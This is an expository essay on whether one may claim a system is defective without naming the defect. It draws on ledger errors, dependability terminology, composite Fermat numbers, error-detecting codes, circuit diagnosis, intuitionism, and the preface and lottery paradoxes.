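# Asserting that a system is defective without identifying the defect

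## What it means to call a system defective without naming the defect

A person may have good reason to think that something is wrong with a system and still be unable to say what. The system may be a book, an argument, a machine, a computer program or a model that has learned its behaviour from data. People who work with faulty things differ on whether that person has enough evidence to believe the system is defective, and whether they may say so, before anyone has found the defect.

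In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk enters every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another, for the same amount. Total debits must therefore equal total credits. The practice is old. Swetz's *Mathematical Treasure* describes a 1914 book on the subject that drew on Luca Pacioli's *Summa* of 1494. Suppose that at the end of the year the debits come to 48,310 and the credits to 48,130. Some entry or sum must be wrong. The clerk may have written a credit of 310 as 130, or put a credit of 90 in the debit column, which drives the totals apart by twice that amount, or added badly. There could also be two mistakes, one of 200 and one of 20 in the opposite direction. The merchant who owns the ledger doesn't know what happened, but he will still say that the ledger is wrong and start looking for the mistake.

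### Specification, failure and defect

A *specification* is the standard, written or implied, for judging whether a system is sound or defective. A *failure* is observed behaviour that departs from that standard. A *defect* is the feature of the system that causes failures, or would in the right conditions. For the ledger, the specification includes the rule that the totals agree, the failure is the gap of 180, and the defect is whatever entry or sum produced the gap.

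Engineers who design computers for work where breakdowns have serious consequences have refined this vocabulary since the 1980s. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to failure, and a *fault* is the error's "adjudged or hypothesized cause". The paper accepts "defect" as another word for certain faults, and the two words are interchangeable here. In these terms, the miswritten credit is the fault, the wrong balance in that customer's account is the error, and the unequal totals are the failure.

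This scheme allows for defects that never show. A fault is dormant until some input activates it, and an error may stay inside the system without reaching its users. If the clerk forgets a sale, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, the totals agree even though the ledger is wrong.

Inferring a fault from a failure is much safer than the reverse, because it holds almost by definition. A failure results from an error, and whatever caused the error is a fault, so some fault exists whether or not anyone can identify it. On this account, even an outside disturbance such as a power surge can do harm only where the system already has a weakness that lets it in.

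The definitions cannot establish whether the event was a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system may comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. For this reason, they call failures "subjective and disputable". The mechanism that detects failures can also raise a false alarm. A reported failure therefore points to a fault somewhere among the system, the specification and the detection mechanism, and anyone who blames the system needs some reason to trust the other two.

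### Four grades of identification

"I don't know what's wrong with it" can describe quite different states of knowledge. It helps to separate four:

1. *An inferred defect.* Nobody has seen a failure, but there is reason to think that a defect exists. The ledger has 9,000 entries, nobody has totalled it yet, and this clerk has never kept so long a book without a slip.
2. *An unexplained failure.* The totals differ, and the cause is unknown.
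3. *A located defect.* The trouble is in the wool account on page 60, though nobody can yet say what went wrong there.
4. *An explained defect.* The clerk reversed two digits of a credit in the wool account when he copied it from the daybook.

Engineering practice has similar steps, though they do not match these exactly. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), separates fault detection from fault isolation, the later step of determining the kind and location of the fault. Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of faults during development into verification, diagnosis and correction. An engineer first checks whether the system has the properties it should have, and looks for the fault responsible only if it does not. They call work on inferred defects "fault forecasting", which includes estimating how many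 faults a system currently contains.

Someone who calls a system defective *without identifying the defect* is in one of the first two positions. They have either inferred that a defect exists or seen a failure they can't explain. These positions have little in common except that neither names the defect.

The evidence for an inferred defect comes mostly from outside the system, from the record of similar systems or from how people made this one. For example, Avižienis and colleagues report that people typically keep finding design faults in a microprocessor throughout its life, so the buyer of a new chip has reason to expect faults that nobody has listed. Later in the same paper, they remark that specifications are likely to contain faults, "as does any system", which attributes unidentified defects to every system.

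Such inferences depend on how far evidence about one system applies to another. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that evidence about one program rarely bears on the next, because software engineers, unlike factories, rarely produce the same thing twice. That seems right for a program when related programs have a mixed record. The objection matters less when nearly all known related programs have had faults, because it then makes little difference which one we choose for the comparison.

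An unexplained failure is evidence from the system itself. One clear observation may be enough, and the merchant with unequal totals does not need to know how other merchants' ledgers turned out. But others may be unable to repeat the observation. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults that remain in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. An operator may therefore be right about a failure seen only once and never be able to show it to anyone else.

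Arguments can fail in this way too. In a paradox, respectable lines of reasoning lead to conflicting answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* observes that such a riddle reveals an inconsistency immediately, while we correct the deep error behind it in the long run. Philosophers have discussed some of these riddles for twenty-five centuries.

### Believing, knowing and saying that some defect exists

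"Some entry in this ledger is wrong" is an *existential claim*, a claim that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. A *witness* is a particular instance that makes the claim true: entry 212, say, if entry 212 is wrong. With 400 entries numbered in order, the claim amounts to a long disjunction:

entry 1 is wrong, or entry 2 is wrong, or … or entry 400 is wrong.

A person can be sure that the disjunction is true without being sure of any part of it. Suppose the merchant has established that exactly one of the 400 entries is wrong but has no idea which. He is certain that some entry is wrong, but he gives each entry only a 1 in 400 chance of being wrong. It is therefore true that he believes some entry is wrong, but false that there is some entry he believes to be wrong. Much of the disagreement over unnamed defects comes from confusing these two claims.

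To *believe* a claim is to hold it true. A *credence* is a degree of confidence, given as a probability from 0 to 1. A belief has *justification* if the believer has good enough reasons for it, whether or not it is true. For example, a merchant who misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 may be justified in believing that his ledger is wrong, even though it is right. *Knowledge* requires at least truth, and philosophers dispute what else it requires. To *assert* a claim is to present it to others as true, and there is a separate dispute about which of the other conditions a speaker must meet first.

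Authors often write in their prefaces that the book is bound to contain errors. In *This paper surely contains some errors*, Kim accepts that this assertion is reasonable but denies that one can infer from it that the author rationally believes the book contains errors. He thinks this inference motivates the preface paradox.

Some philosophers also deny that knowledge is a very strong kind of belief. Longworth (2016), in *Enough is Enough*, traces this view from John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, to J. L. Austin. Cook Wilson held that stronger evidence never adds up to knowledge, because even strong evidence is compatible with the claim being false. Austin's example was a pig. Tracks and buckets of feed are evidence that a pig is about, but once the pig is in plain view, the question is settled and nobody is collecting evidence any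 more. An unexplained failure is hard to fit into this account, because the sums in a ledger may rule out its being sound even though nobody has seen the defect itself.

For credences there is an exact rule for taking new evidence into account. Let D be the claim that a system has at least one defect, and A the event that some check raises an alarm. Bayes' rule says:

P(D given A) = P(A given D) × P(D) ÷ P(A)

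P(D) is the credence, before the check, that the system is defective. It often comes from the *base rate*, the share of systems of this kind that are defective. P(A) is the overall chance of an alarm, whether the system is defective or sound.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of ledgers like this one contain a mistake. A second clerk leafs through the book and reports that something looks off, but can't say what. He reports this for 60 per cent of ledgers with mistakes and 10 per cent of those without. The chance of a report is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, and the credence that this ledger contains a mistake rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6. Had he reported nothing, it would have fallen to 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.1. The calculation does not refer to any particular entry. The clerk's vague report is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often he makes it about ledgers without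 mistakes. Bayes' rule has no bearing on whether a credence of 0.6 entitles anyone to say flatly that the ledger is wrong.

### The witness requirement and the opposite view

The *witness requirement* is the thesis that one may assert that a system is defective only if one can name a defect in it. It looks absurd as a rule for merchants. It is more attractive when the accuser is a hostile reviewer or a business rival, because a charge without particulars is easy to make, as when someone says that a long book must contain a mistake somewhere.

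Such a claim is also hard to answer. Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, points out that observation can show a computer system to be insecure, but no test can show that an arbitrary system is secure. An engineer who is told that there is "a hole in it somewhere" can test for a year and find nothing. Her tests should make everyone less confident that the hole exists, but the accuser can always answer that it is somewhere else. If he has to name the hole, she can check for it and either repair it or show that it is not there.

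In his essay "Other Minds" (1946), Austin came close to requiring that a critic name the defect. In his example, someone claims to know from its red head that the bird in the garden is a goldfinch, and a critic objects that this is not enough. Austin thought the critic must have some more or less definite lack in mind, such as that a red head doesn't rule out a woodpecker, and must be ready to specify it if pressed. He wrote that enough is enough and "it doesn't mean everything". *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited* (2022) reports his related rule that the speaker need not show that the bird isn't stuffed unless there is a special reason to suspect that it is.

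This may not be enough to justify the witness requirement. Austin was writing about challenges to a claim of knowledge, and he wanted the challenger to give a reason for doubt. The merchant has a reason, and he can specify the lack exactly (the totals differ by 180), even though he cannot name the wrong entry. Requiring a definite reason would therefore exclude the idle accuser's claim but allow the merchant's, while requiring a named defect would exclude both.

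The opposite view is that one may assert that a system has some defect without identifying it, provided the evidence is as strong as any other claim of that weight would require. The other side can still answer the charge by attacking the evidence, which the speaker has to produce. The clerk can demand a recount, or argue that the merchant left out a page or that the comparison with his earlier ledgers is unfair because somebody else kept half of them. This view has difficulty with evidence that nobody else can inspect, such as an expert's bad feeling about a design, because producing that evidence amounts to repeating the charge.

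In safety engineering, an assurance case is a structured argument, usually drawn as a diagram, that leads from evidence to a top claim about a system, such as that it is safe. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which a reviewer may attach a doubt to any node of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The node immediately counts as unsupported, as do the claims above it, up to the top claim, and nobody can treat the case as complete. Someone must later either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or refine it into a more specific objection with its own argument. If that argument succeeds, the developers must change the case, and possibly the system, unless they explicitly accept the flaw as a small enough residual risk.

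In this scheme, even the vaguest doubt has to point at some node. It blocks the verdict "shown to be safe", which is much weaker than establishing the verdict "defective". This suits fields where the builder bears the burden of proof and a delay does less harm than an accident. It leaves open what a reviewer may say about a finished system when she bears the burden of proof.

Some of the evidence on the dispute comes from theory and scholarship. It includes proofs that show an error exists without locating it, probability theory, the study of what speakers commit themselves to, and the history of science. The rest comes from practice and includes statistical estimates of undiscovered defects, tests of learned systems, experiments on how people and machines find faults, and court cases about products whose defect nobody could identify.

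## Proofs that an error exists without showing where

The merchant's unequal totals prove that his ledger contains a mistake but don't show where it is. Mathematicians and engineers have many checks like this. In some cases, they proved that something was wrong decades before anyone found the fault.

### Composite numbers with no known factor

A whole number greater than 1 is *prime* if its only factors are 1 and itself, and *composite* otherwise. Many ciphers need large primes, and a composite number is defective only when a prime is needed. The specification is that the number has no factor between 1 and itself, and any such factor is a defect.

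By a seventeenth-century theorem of Pierre de Fermat, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So if 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1 on division by 91. Since 2^12 = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, we can remove twos from the product twelve at a time without changing the remainder. And since 90 = 7 × 12 + 6, 2^90 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. So 91 is composite, and some number between 1 and 91 divides it. Its factors are 7 and 13, but the proof doesn't use them.

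Number theorists call the 2 in this argument a *Fermat witness*. It shows that 91 fails Fermat's test for some base, but it doesn't identify a divisor of 91. Anyone who doubts that 91 is composite can still repeat the calculation and look for a mistake in it.

The test can prove that a number is composite, but not that it is prime. If we use 3 instead of 2, 3^6 = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, and 90 is a multiple of 6, so 3^90 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91. Testing only 3 would therefore not have revealed that 91 is composite.

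Looking for the factor is easier than running the test for a number this small, but harder for very large numbers. The best examples are the Fermat numbers, F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, and Fermat believed that all the others were too. In 1732, Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides F_5.

Every Fermat number passes Fermat's test with base 2, so a tester has to use another base. In 1877 Théophile Pépin gave an exact criterion: for n of at least 1, F_n is prime if and only if 3^((F_n−1)/2) leaves remainder F_n − 1 when divided by F_n. For example, F_2 = 17 meets the criterion because 3^8 = 6,561 = 385 × 17 + 16, which leaves the required remainder of 16.

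*The Twenty-Fourth Fermat Number Is Composite* (Crandall, Mayer and Papadopoulos, 2001) applies Pépin's test to F_24, which has 5,050,446 digits. The calculation starts from 3 and squares it 16,777,215 times, keeping only the remainder after division by F_24 at each step. The last remainder was not F_24 − 1, so F_24 is composite. The computation took months and determined only whether F_24 is prime.

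Before 2010, there were four Fermat numbers that mathematicians had proved composite without knowing any of their factors: F_14, F_20, F_22 and F_24. Selfridge and Hurwitz, in *Fermat Numbers and Mersenne Numbers*, proved F_14 composite using an IBM 7090 in the 1960s, more than forty years before anyone found a factor. According to *Aiichi Yamasaki's Homepage*, searchers found a prime factor of F_14 and one of F_22 in 2010, which left F_20 and F_24. FermatSearch, a project that coordinates the search for such factors, still counted two numbers of this kind in February 2026, and its *News* page records no factor of either between early 2016 and the end of 2025.

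The searchers know something about the factors of F_24. Any prime factor must be 1 more than a multiple of 2^26 (67,108,864), and by 2001 they had ruled out candidates up to roughly 10^20.

A proof of this kind can also show that a known defect is not the only one. Mathematicians already knew a factor of F_23. Crandall and colleagues showed that the number left after dividing by that factor is also composite, again without factoring it.

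Mathematicians had good reason to expect F_24 to fail the test before anyone ran it. Crandall and colleagues put the chance that F_24 was prime below 1 in 100,000, using a formula based on how thinly primes are spread among large numbers and how far the search for small factors had gone. The same formula gives a much smaller chance for F_33, which has over two and a half billion digits and which Yamasaki described in 2017 as too long to test even on a supercomputer. Like the ledger nobody has totalled, F_33 has a defect that is only inferred, whereas F_24 has failed a test although nobody has found a factor.

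### Codes that detect more errors than they correct

A computer that sends a message as a string of 0s and 1s can add one more bit, a *parity bit*, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The string 1011001 has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0 and the computer sends 10110010. If 10100010 arrives, with three 1s, at least one bit must have changed, but the parity check doesn't show which of the eight. If only the parity bit changed, the message itself is intact. If two bits change, the number of 1s is even again and the check doesn't detect the error.

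Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out the general relation around 1950, after a relay computer that could detect its own errors but not correct them had repeatedly abandoned his weekend jobs. The *distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of places where they differ. A code is a list of permitted strings, and its minimum distance d is the smallest distance between any two of them. Two limits follow:

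- The receiver can detect any pattern of up to d − 1 errors, because it takes at least d changes to turn one permitted string into another.
- She can correct up to t errors, where t is the whole part of (d − 1) ÷ 2. If a received string were within t places of two permitted strings, those two would be at most 2t places apart, which is less than d.

An error-detecting code always lets the receiver detect more errors than she can correct. With a parity bit, the minimum distance d is 2, and she can detect one error but correct none. With d = 3 she can detect two errors or correct one, and with d = 5 she can detect four or correct two.

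Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only permitted strings are 000 and 111, and the receiver gets 010. If she can assume that at most one bit changed, the sender sent 000 and the middle bit is wrong. If two bits may have changed, he could also have sent 111, in which case the outer bits are wrong. She knows in both cases that an error occurred, but she can locate it only under the stronger assumption that at most one bit changed.

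More redundancy can also help locate an error. A bookkeeper who adds up a table both across and down can trace a single wrong figure to the row and column whose totals are wrong. Parity bits for the rows and columns of a grid work the same way. But if two bits in the same row change, that row's parity is still correct and the parity of two columns is wrong, so the receiver knows which columns contain the errors but not which row.

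### Checking a product without finding the wrong entry

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two square matrices A and B, one combines every row of A with every column of B, multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check this that is faster than repeating the multiplication.

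We fill a column r with 0s and 1s by tossing a coin for each entry. We then compute Br, multiply A by the result, and compare this with Cr. If C is right, the two columns agree. Each trial needs only about three million multiplications for the large tables, because it never multiplies two tables together.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94). The mismatch proves that C has a mistake in its bottom row, but not which entry is wrong. Of the four possible choices of r, (0, 1) also reveals the mistake, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not.

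Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is off by some amount e. With all entries of r fixed except entry j, the disagreement in row i is some number s if entry j is 0, and a number that differs from s by e if entry j is 1. These two values cannot both be zero, so at least one choice of entry j exposes the mistake. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2^k. For twenty trials, this is less than one in a million.

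This bound limits the chance of passing a bad product, so the verdict that C is right remains uncertain even after twenty agreements, while a single disagreement proves that C is wrong. The random choice of r matters because always using a column of 1s would only compare row totals, and a row with one entry too high by 5 and another too low by 5 would pass every time.

### A circuit with five suspects

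*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives a general theory of how to infer from a machine's misbehavior that some part of it is faulty. It describes a system by a finite list of components and a set of logical sentences about how they behave when working normally. If an observation contradicts this description combined with the assumption that every component is working normally, then at least one component is abnormal. This conclusion is a disjunction, like the merchant's.

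To narrow down which components are faulty, Reiter uses *conflict sets*, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove every contradiction, where "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set.

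*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) works through a small circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. The five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. M1 multiplies 3 by 2, and M2 and M3 each multiply 2 by 3, so all three should give 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2 to produce the output F, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3 to produce the output G. Both outputs should be 12, but an engineer measures F = 10 and G = 12.

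If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, F would be 12. It is 10, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict set.

The other conflict set is less obvious, because it depends on the output that looks right. Suppose A1, A2, M1 and M3 are all working. M1 gives 6 and A1 gives 10, so M2 must have given 4. M3 gives 6, so A2 should give 4 + 6 = 10, but G is 12. So {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict set too, and the correct reading at G counts against the theory that M2 alone is broken.

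A1 belongs to both conflict sets, and so does M1. Either of them could therefore account for everything alone. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it needs a partner from the other set, and the partner must be A2 or M3, since A1 and M1 need no help. There are four minimal diagnoses:

| Faulty components | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| A1 | It added 6 and 6 and gave 10 |
| M1 | It gave 4 instead of 6 |
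| M2 and A2 | M2 gave 4, and A2 added 4 and 6 and gave 12 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 gave 4 and M3 gave 8 |

No component appears in all four, so the engineer can be certain that the circuit is faulty without being certain that any particular part is. Five components, each working or broken, allow 32 combinations. The measurements show that the circuit is faulty because they rule out the combination in which nothing is broken, but they rule out only four others: A2, M3 or M2 broken alone, and A2 and M3 broken together.

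As with the repeated bits, an extra assumption would bring her closer to the fault. Earlier diagnostic programs assumed that only one component had failed. Under that assumption, the fault must be in A1 or M1, the two components that the conflict sets share. De Kleer and Williams do not assume this, and recommend measuring the output of M1 next. If it is 4, M1 is broken. If it is 6, M1 worked correctly this time and the other three diagnoses remain.

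### Does an existence claim need a witness?

Intuitionist mathematicians object to a step in some of these proofs. L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, held in the early twentieth century that proving something exists requires constructing it, or at least having a method that is sure to produce it. In 1921 Hermann Weyl, for a time his ally, compared a bare existence claim to a paper that announces a treasure without disclosing its location. The philosopher Michael Dummett later defended intuitionism with a theory of meaning. On his view, we understand a mathematical statement by knowing what would count as a proof of it. To prove that some number has a property, he held, one must give a particular number and a proof that it has the property, or a way of obtaining both.

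Reiter's argument assumes that all the components are working and derives a contradiction. An intuitionist agrees that they are therefore not all working, but doesn't agree that it always follows that some particular component is broken, because refuting "all of them work" need not supply an example. This difference is serious for infinite collections. For example, if we derive a contradiction from the assumption that every digit in an endless sequence is 0, we may have no idea how far we would have to read to find a nonzero digit.

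The circuit has only five components, though, and the engineer can check each of them. She already knows the circuit's five inputs and two outputs. If she also measures the outputs of the three multipliers, she will know every component's inputs and output and can compare them with that component's rule. The components cannot all pass, since that would contradict the reading at F. She therefore knows, before taking the three measurements, that they will expose a faulty part. Brouwer himself accepted such reasoning for finite collections whose members we can test one by one.

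The same reply works for 91. If it is composite, it has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 9.5, so dividing by each whole number from 2 to 9 must find one. For F_24 the search is also finite, but it runs through numbers of up to about two and a half million digits, and no computer could finish it. Dummett was content with a method that would work in principle. Someone who insists on a search that people could really carry out will reject that reply, and should perhaps doubt that "F_24 has a factor" is established at all. That doubt seems hard to justify, since people really did carry out the calculation by Crandall and colleagues.

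Even if the constructivists are right, their view gives little support to the witness requirement. They would let the engineer claim that some component is broken as soon as she has a method for finding it, while the witness requirement would make her wait until she had used the method.

The reply is weaker for the parity bit. The receiver has only eight bits to consider, but she can check them only against what the sender transmitted. If he has deleted his copy, no method will find the changed bit. Deleting the copy leaves the message just as corrupted and the receiver's evidence unchanged, yet a strict constructivist might then refuse to say that some particular bit changed. I think this is a reason not to extend the constructivist rule from mathematics to physical systems, where the record needed to find a witness can disappear.

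### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof here has premises, and someone who accepts the reasoning can still reject the conclusion by rejecting one of them.

Proving that a component is faulty requires assuming that the specification is correct. De Kleer and Williams assume that the designer got the circuit right and that the engineer's description of it is accurate. Suppose that a wire feeds M1 a 2 where the drawing shows a 3. M1 then correctly multiplies 2 by 2 to give 4, and the outputs F and G are 10 and 12, even though all five components work correctly. If the assembler connected the wire to the wrong input, the circuit is defective, but the fault is in the wiring, which was not on the list of suspects. If the assembler followed the designer's intention and the draughtsman made a mistake, only the drawing is wrong. De Kleer and Williams note that an engineer repairing a machine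 trusts the model and blames the machine, whereas a scientist forming a theory trusts the object and blames the model. The mismatch may be the same in both cases, which is close to the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis is at fault.

The argument also assumes that the observation is correct. If the meter on F is broken and the true output is 12, the engineer will wrongly conclude that the circuit is faulty. She can guard against this by adding the meter to the list of components. The meter then belongs to both conflict sets, since both depend on the reading of 10, and "the meter on F is faulty" becomes a fifth diagnosis. She can then be certain only that the circuit or the meter is faulty.

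Reiter's theory does expose some bad premises. He shows that a diagnosis exists only if the system description and the observation are consistent when we assume nothing about which components work. If no combination of broken parts could produce what the engineer saw, she has misdescribed the system or misread it. But this check helps little when a broken component may do anything, because some combination of faults will then fit almost any reading, including a mistaken one.

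The computer that runs the test must also be reliable. Selfridge and Hurwitz report at least four machine errors in their runs on a single number before two results agreed. An error in Pépin's test nearly always favours the verdict "composite", because a prime must leave one exact remainder out of more than 2^(2^n) possible ones, and a computer that makes a mistake partway through will almost certainly end on a different one. Two faulty runs would therefore be expected to agree that the number is composite, so their agreement on that verdict would not prove it.

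For this reason, Crandall and colleagues compared the final remainders digit for digit, not just the verdicts. The remainders came from two independently written programs on separate machines, and they matched completely. Both programs used arithmetic that involves rounding, so the team also stored intermediate remainders from one of the runs and had other computers recalculate the stretches between them using only whole numbers. For the earlier proof about F_22, which two teams had reached separately, they estimated the chance that random errors at both sites would produce the same final remainder at about 1 in 10^1,000,000. That estimate does not cover a mistake that both teams made in the same way, which they guarded against by using different software on different machines.

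## What the probability of an unknown defect justifies

Mathematicians expect F_33 to be composite without having tested it. Most people who suspect a defect they can't identify also lack proof. They have only a probability that something is wrong, usually lower than the probability that F_33 is composite. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what such a probability entitles a person to believe, and one of their standard examples is an author who apologises for mistakes he hasn't found.

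### The author who expects mistakes

In the preface to his *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952), R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that the "errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault". Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, argued that such an admission is often sincere and not just polite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1982 reprint of Wilder's book has three pages of errata, so he was right that it contained errors.

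Makinson considers an author who believes every statement, s1 to sn, in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his other books, among statements he once believed, so he has good reason to believe that at least one of s1 to sn is false. But this belief and his beliefs in s1 to sn cannot all be true, and he can see that. Philosophers had generally held that no rational person knowingly has such a set of beliefs, but Makinson concluded, "The man is being rational though inconsistent."

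Makinson tentatively proposed distinguishing the rationality of a belief from the rationality of a set of beliefs. The example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface, but not that the whole set is. He admitted that this has an unwelcome consequence, since an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. He gave no advice on which to change, and any particular choice looks arbitrary.

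### From each statement to the whole book

Makinson's paper contains no probabilities, but adding them makes the author's position clearer. Suppose his book has 1,000 statements, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If the truth of some makes no difference to the chances of the others, the probability that all are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent.

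Statements in real books are rarely independent, because an author may take a hundred dates from the same chronicle. Without independence, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

The lower bound is 0.1 per cent, the chance that s1 is false, because any book in which s1 is false has at least one error. The chance of at least one error is exactly 0.1 per cent if the statements are either all true or all false. For example, they might be 1,000 readings from one instrument, with a 0.1 per cent chance that a technician set it wrongly and made every reading false.

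The upper bound on the chance of at least one error is the sum of the statements' separate chances of error. The sum counts each outcome with one error once and each outcome with several errors several times, so it is never less than the chance of at least one error. For 100 statements the sum is 10 per cent, so the chance of an error cannot be higher than that, however the statements are related. For 1,000 statements the sum is 100 per cent. The chance reaches 100 per cent if the book is certain to contain exactly one error and each statement is equally likely to be the false one, because then no outcome is counted more than once.

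| How the errors are related | Chance of at least one | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 statements stand or fall together | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 independent groups of ten, each standing or falling together | 9.5% | 1 |
| All 1,000 statements are independent | 63% | 1 |
| Exactly one statement is false | 100% | 1 |

The average number of errors is the same in every row. An author who knows only how reliable his statements are can work out that average, but he can't tell whether an error is likely.

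The record of his earlier books helps because it concerns whole books and so already reflects any connections between their statements. He can also use it to correct his estimate of his own accuracy. If he has written ten books of this length and each contained a mistake, then 99.9 per cent is probably too high. If each statement had that chance of being true, independently of the others, all ten books would contain mistakes only about 1 per cent of the time.

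### Chips, lottery tickets and gatecrashers

Probabilities like these are counterexamples to some plausible rules about evidence. Suppose an inspector certifies that exactly one chip in a box of 1,000 is bad but doesn't record which one, and a manufacturer builds all 1,000 into a machine that works only if every chip works.

A person can have reason to believe that some part of a machine is defective without having reason to believe it of any particular part. Like the merchant with one wrong entry in 400, the manufacturer is certain that some chip is bad, though each is 99.9 per cent likely to be good. Someone who denies this might reply that a 0.1 per cent chance is still a slight reason to suspect each chip. But the same evidence can support the claim that some chip is bad while counting against the claim that any given chip is. If the manufacturer had expected about ten bad chips in the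 box, the certificate would make it certain that there is a bad one and also cut the chance that any given chip is bad from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The machine also shows that someone can have reason to trust each part of a system without having reason to trust the whole. The manufacturer could sensibly use any one of the chips in another device, but he is certain that the machine containing all of them is faulty.

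Lotteries count against a further rule, that a true belief is knowledge if it is probable enough. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, but most people are reluctant to say before the draw that the holder of a losing ticket knows it will lose. They are willing to say the holder knows it has lost once a newsreader has announced the winning number, although newsreaders sometimes misread numbers.

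A sceptic can argue from this that we know almost nothing about the world. Almost anything we claim to know is less probable than the belief that a given ticket will lose a large enough lottery, and that belief isn't knowledge. The argument assumes that a known claim can never be less probable than one that isn't known. It seems better to reject that assumption and accept that knowledge depends on something besides probability.

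Martin Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* makes the same point about justification with an example adapted from L. Jonathan Cohen. A hundred people attended a concert for which the organisers sold one ticket, so 99 of them were gatecrashers. Joe attended, and we know nothing else about him. The probability that he gatecrashed is 99 per cent, but few of us would tell his employer that he did. Smith reports that courts in many jurisdictions would not find against him on this evidence. A court could find against him if a witness testified that she saw him climb the fence, even though witnesses lie and make mistakes, and her testimony may well make his guilt less than 99 per cent likely.

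The example applies to inferred defects. Suppose a woman buys a car and knows only that 99 in 100 cars of that model left the factory with a fault. Her evidence that the car is faulty is like our evidence against Joe. If the car stalls on the way home, she has evidence about this car in particular, like the witness's evidence about Joe, even if it leaves the probability of a fault below 99 per cent.

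### What to give up

Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that a lottery creates a paradox about belief if a person may believe whatever is at least 99 per cent probable. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, this rule allows her to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 100. If she may also combine her justified beliefs, she may believe that every ticket will lose. But she knows that one ticket will win, so she may believe a contradiction.

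Kyburg kept the probability rule but gave up the rule that someone who may believe each of two claims may also believe their conjunction. He did so because small risks add up. Two independent claims that are each 99 per cent probable are only about 98 per cent probable together, so their conjunction falls short of the standard that each met. On this view, Makinson's author may believe each of his 1,000 statements and also that one of them is false, provided he doesn't believe that all of them are true. Richard Foley and David Christensen have defended versions of this response, and *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* (Littlejohn 2024) also argues that a rational person can believe a set of claims she knows to be inconsistent.

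We often change our minds because someone shows us that our beliefs conflict. If we may live with a known inconsistency, it is hard to see why a paradox should move anyone. One answer is that inconsistency matters more in a small set of beliefs than in a large one. This follows from the upper bound on errors, because if some claims can't all be true, their separate chances of being false must add up to at least 1. With three claims, at least one must have a chance of 1/3 or more of being false, so nobody can be very confident of all three. With 1,001 claims, each can be 99.9 per cent probable. An author can therefore tolerate the conflict between his preface and his book, even though nobody should tolerate a conflict among the three premises of a short argument.

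The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for Kyburg, who tolerated inconsistent sets of beliefs but not belief in a contradiction. A logic student must pick 100 truths from a list in which every sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction. She believes each of her answers but, out of modesty, also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, that answer is a contradiction, and she believes it. If they are all right, her belief that at least one is wrong is itself a contradiction, because it denies that these logical truths are all true. Probability rules usually give every logical truth a probability of 1, so they can't easily represent her reasonable doubts about her own logic.

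Another response is to deny that the author can rationally believe everything in his book. Sharon Ryan, in *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), holds that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but only if she doesn't know it is inconsistent. The author knows his beliefs are inconsistent, so he must give up at least one of them. If his evidence for every statement is equally good, he has no reason to drop one and keep the rest, and dropping all of them seems excessive for a careful writer.

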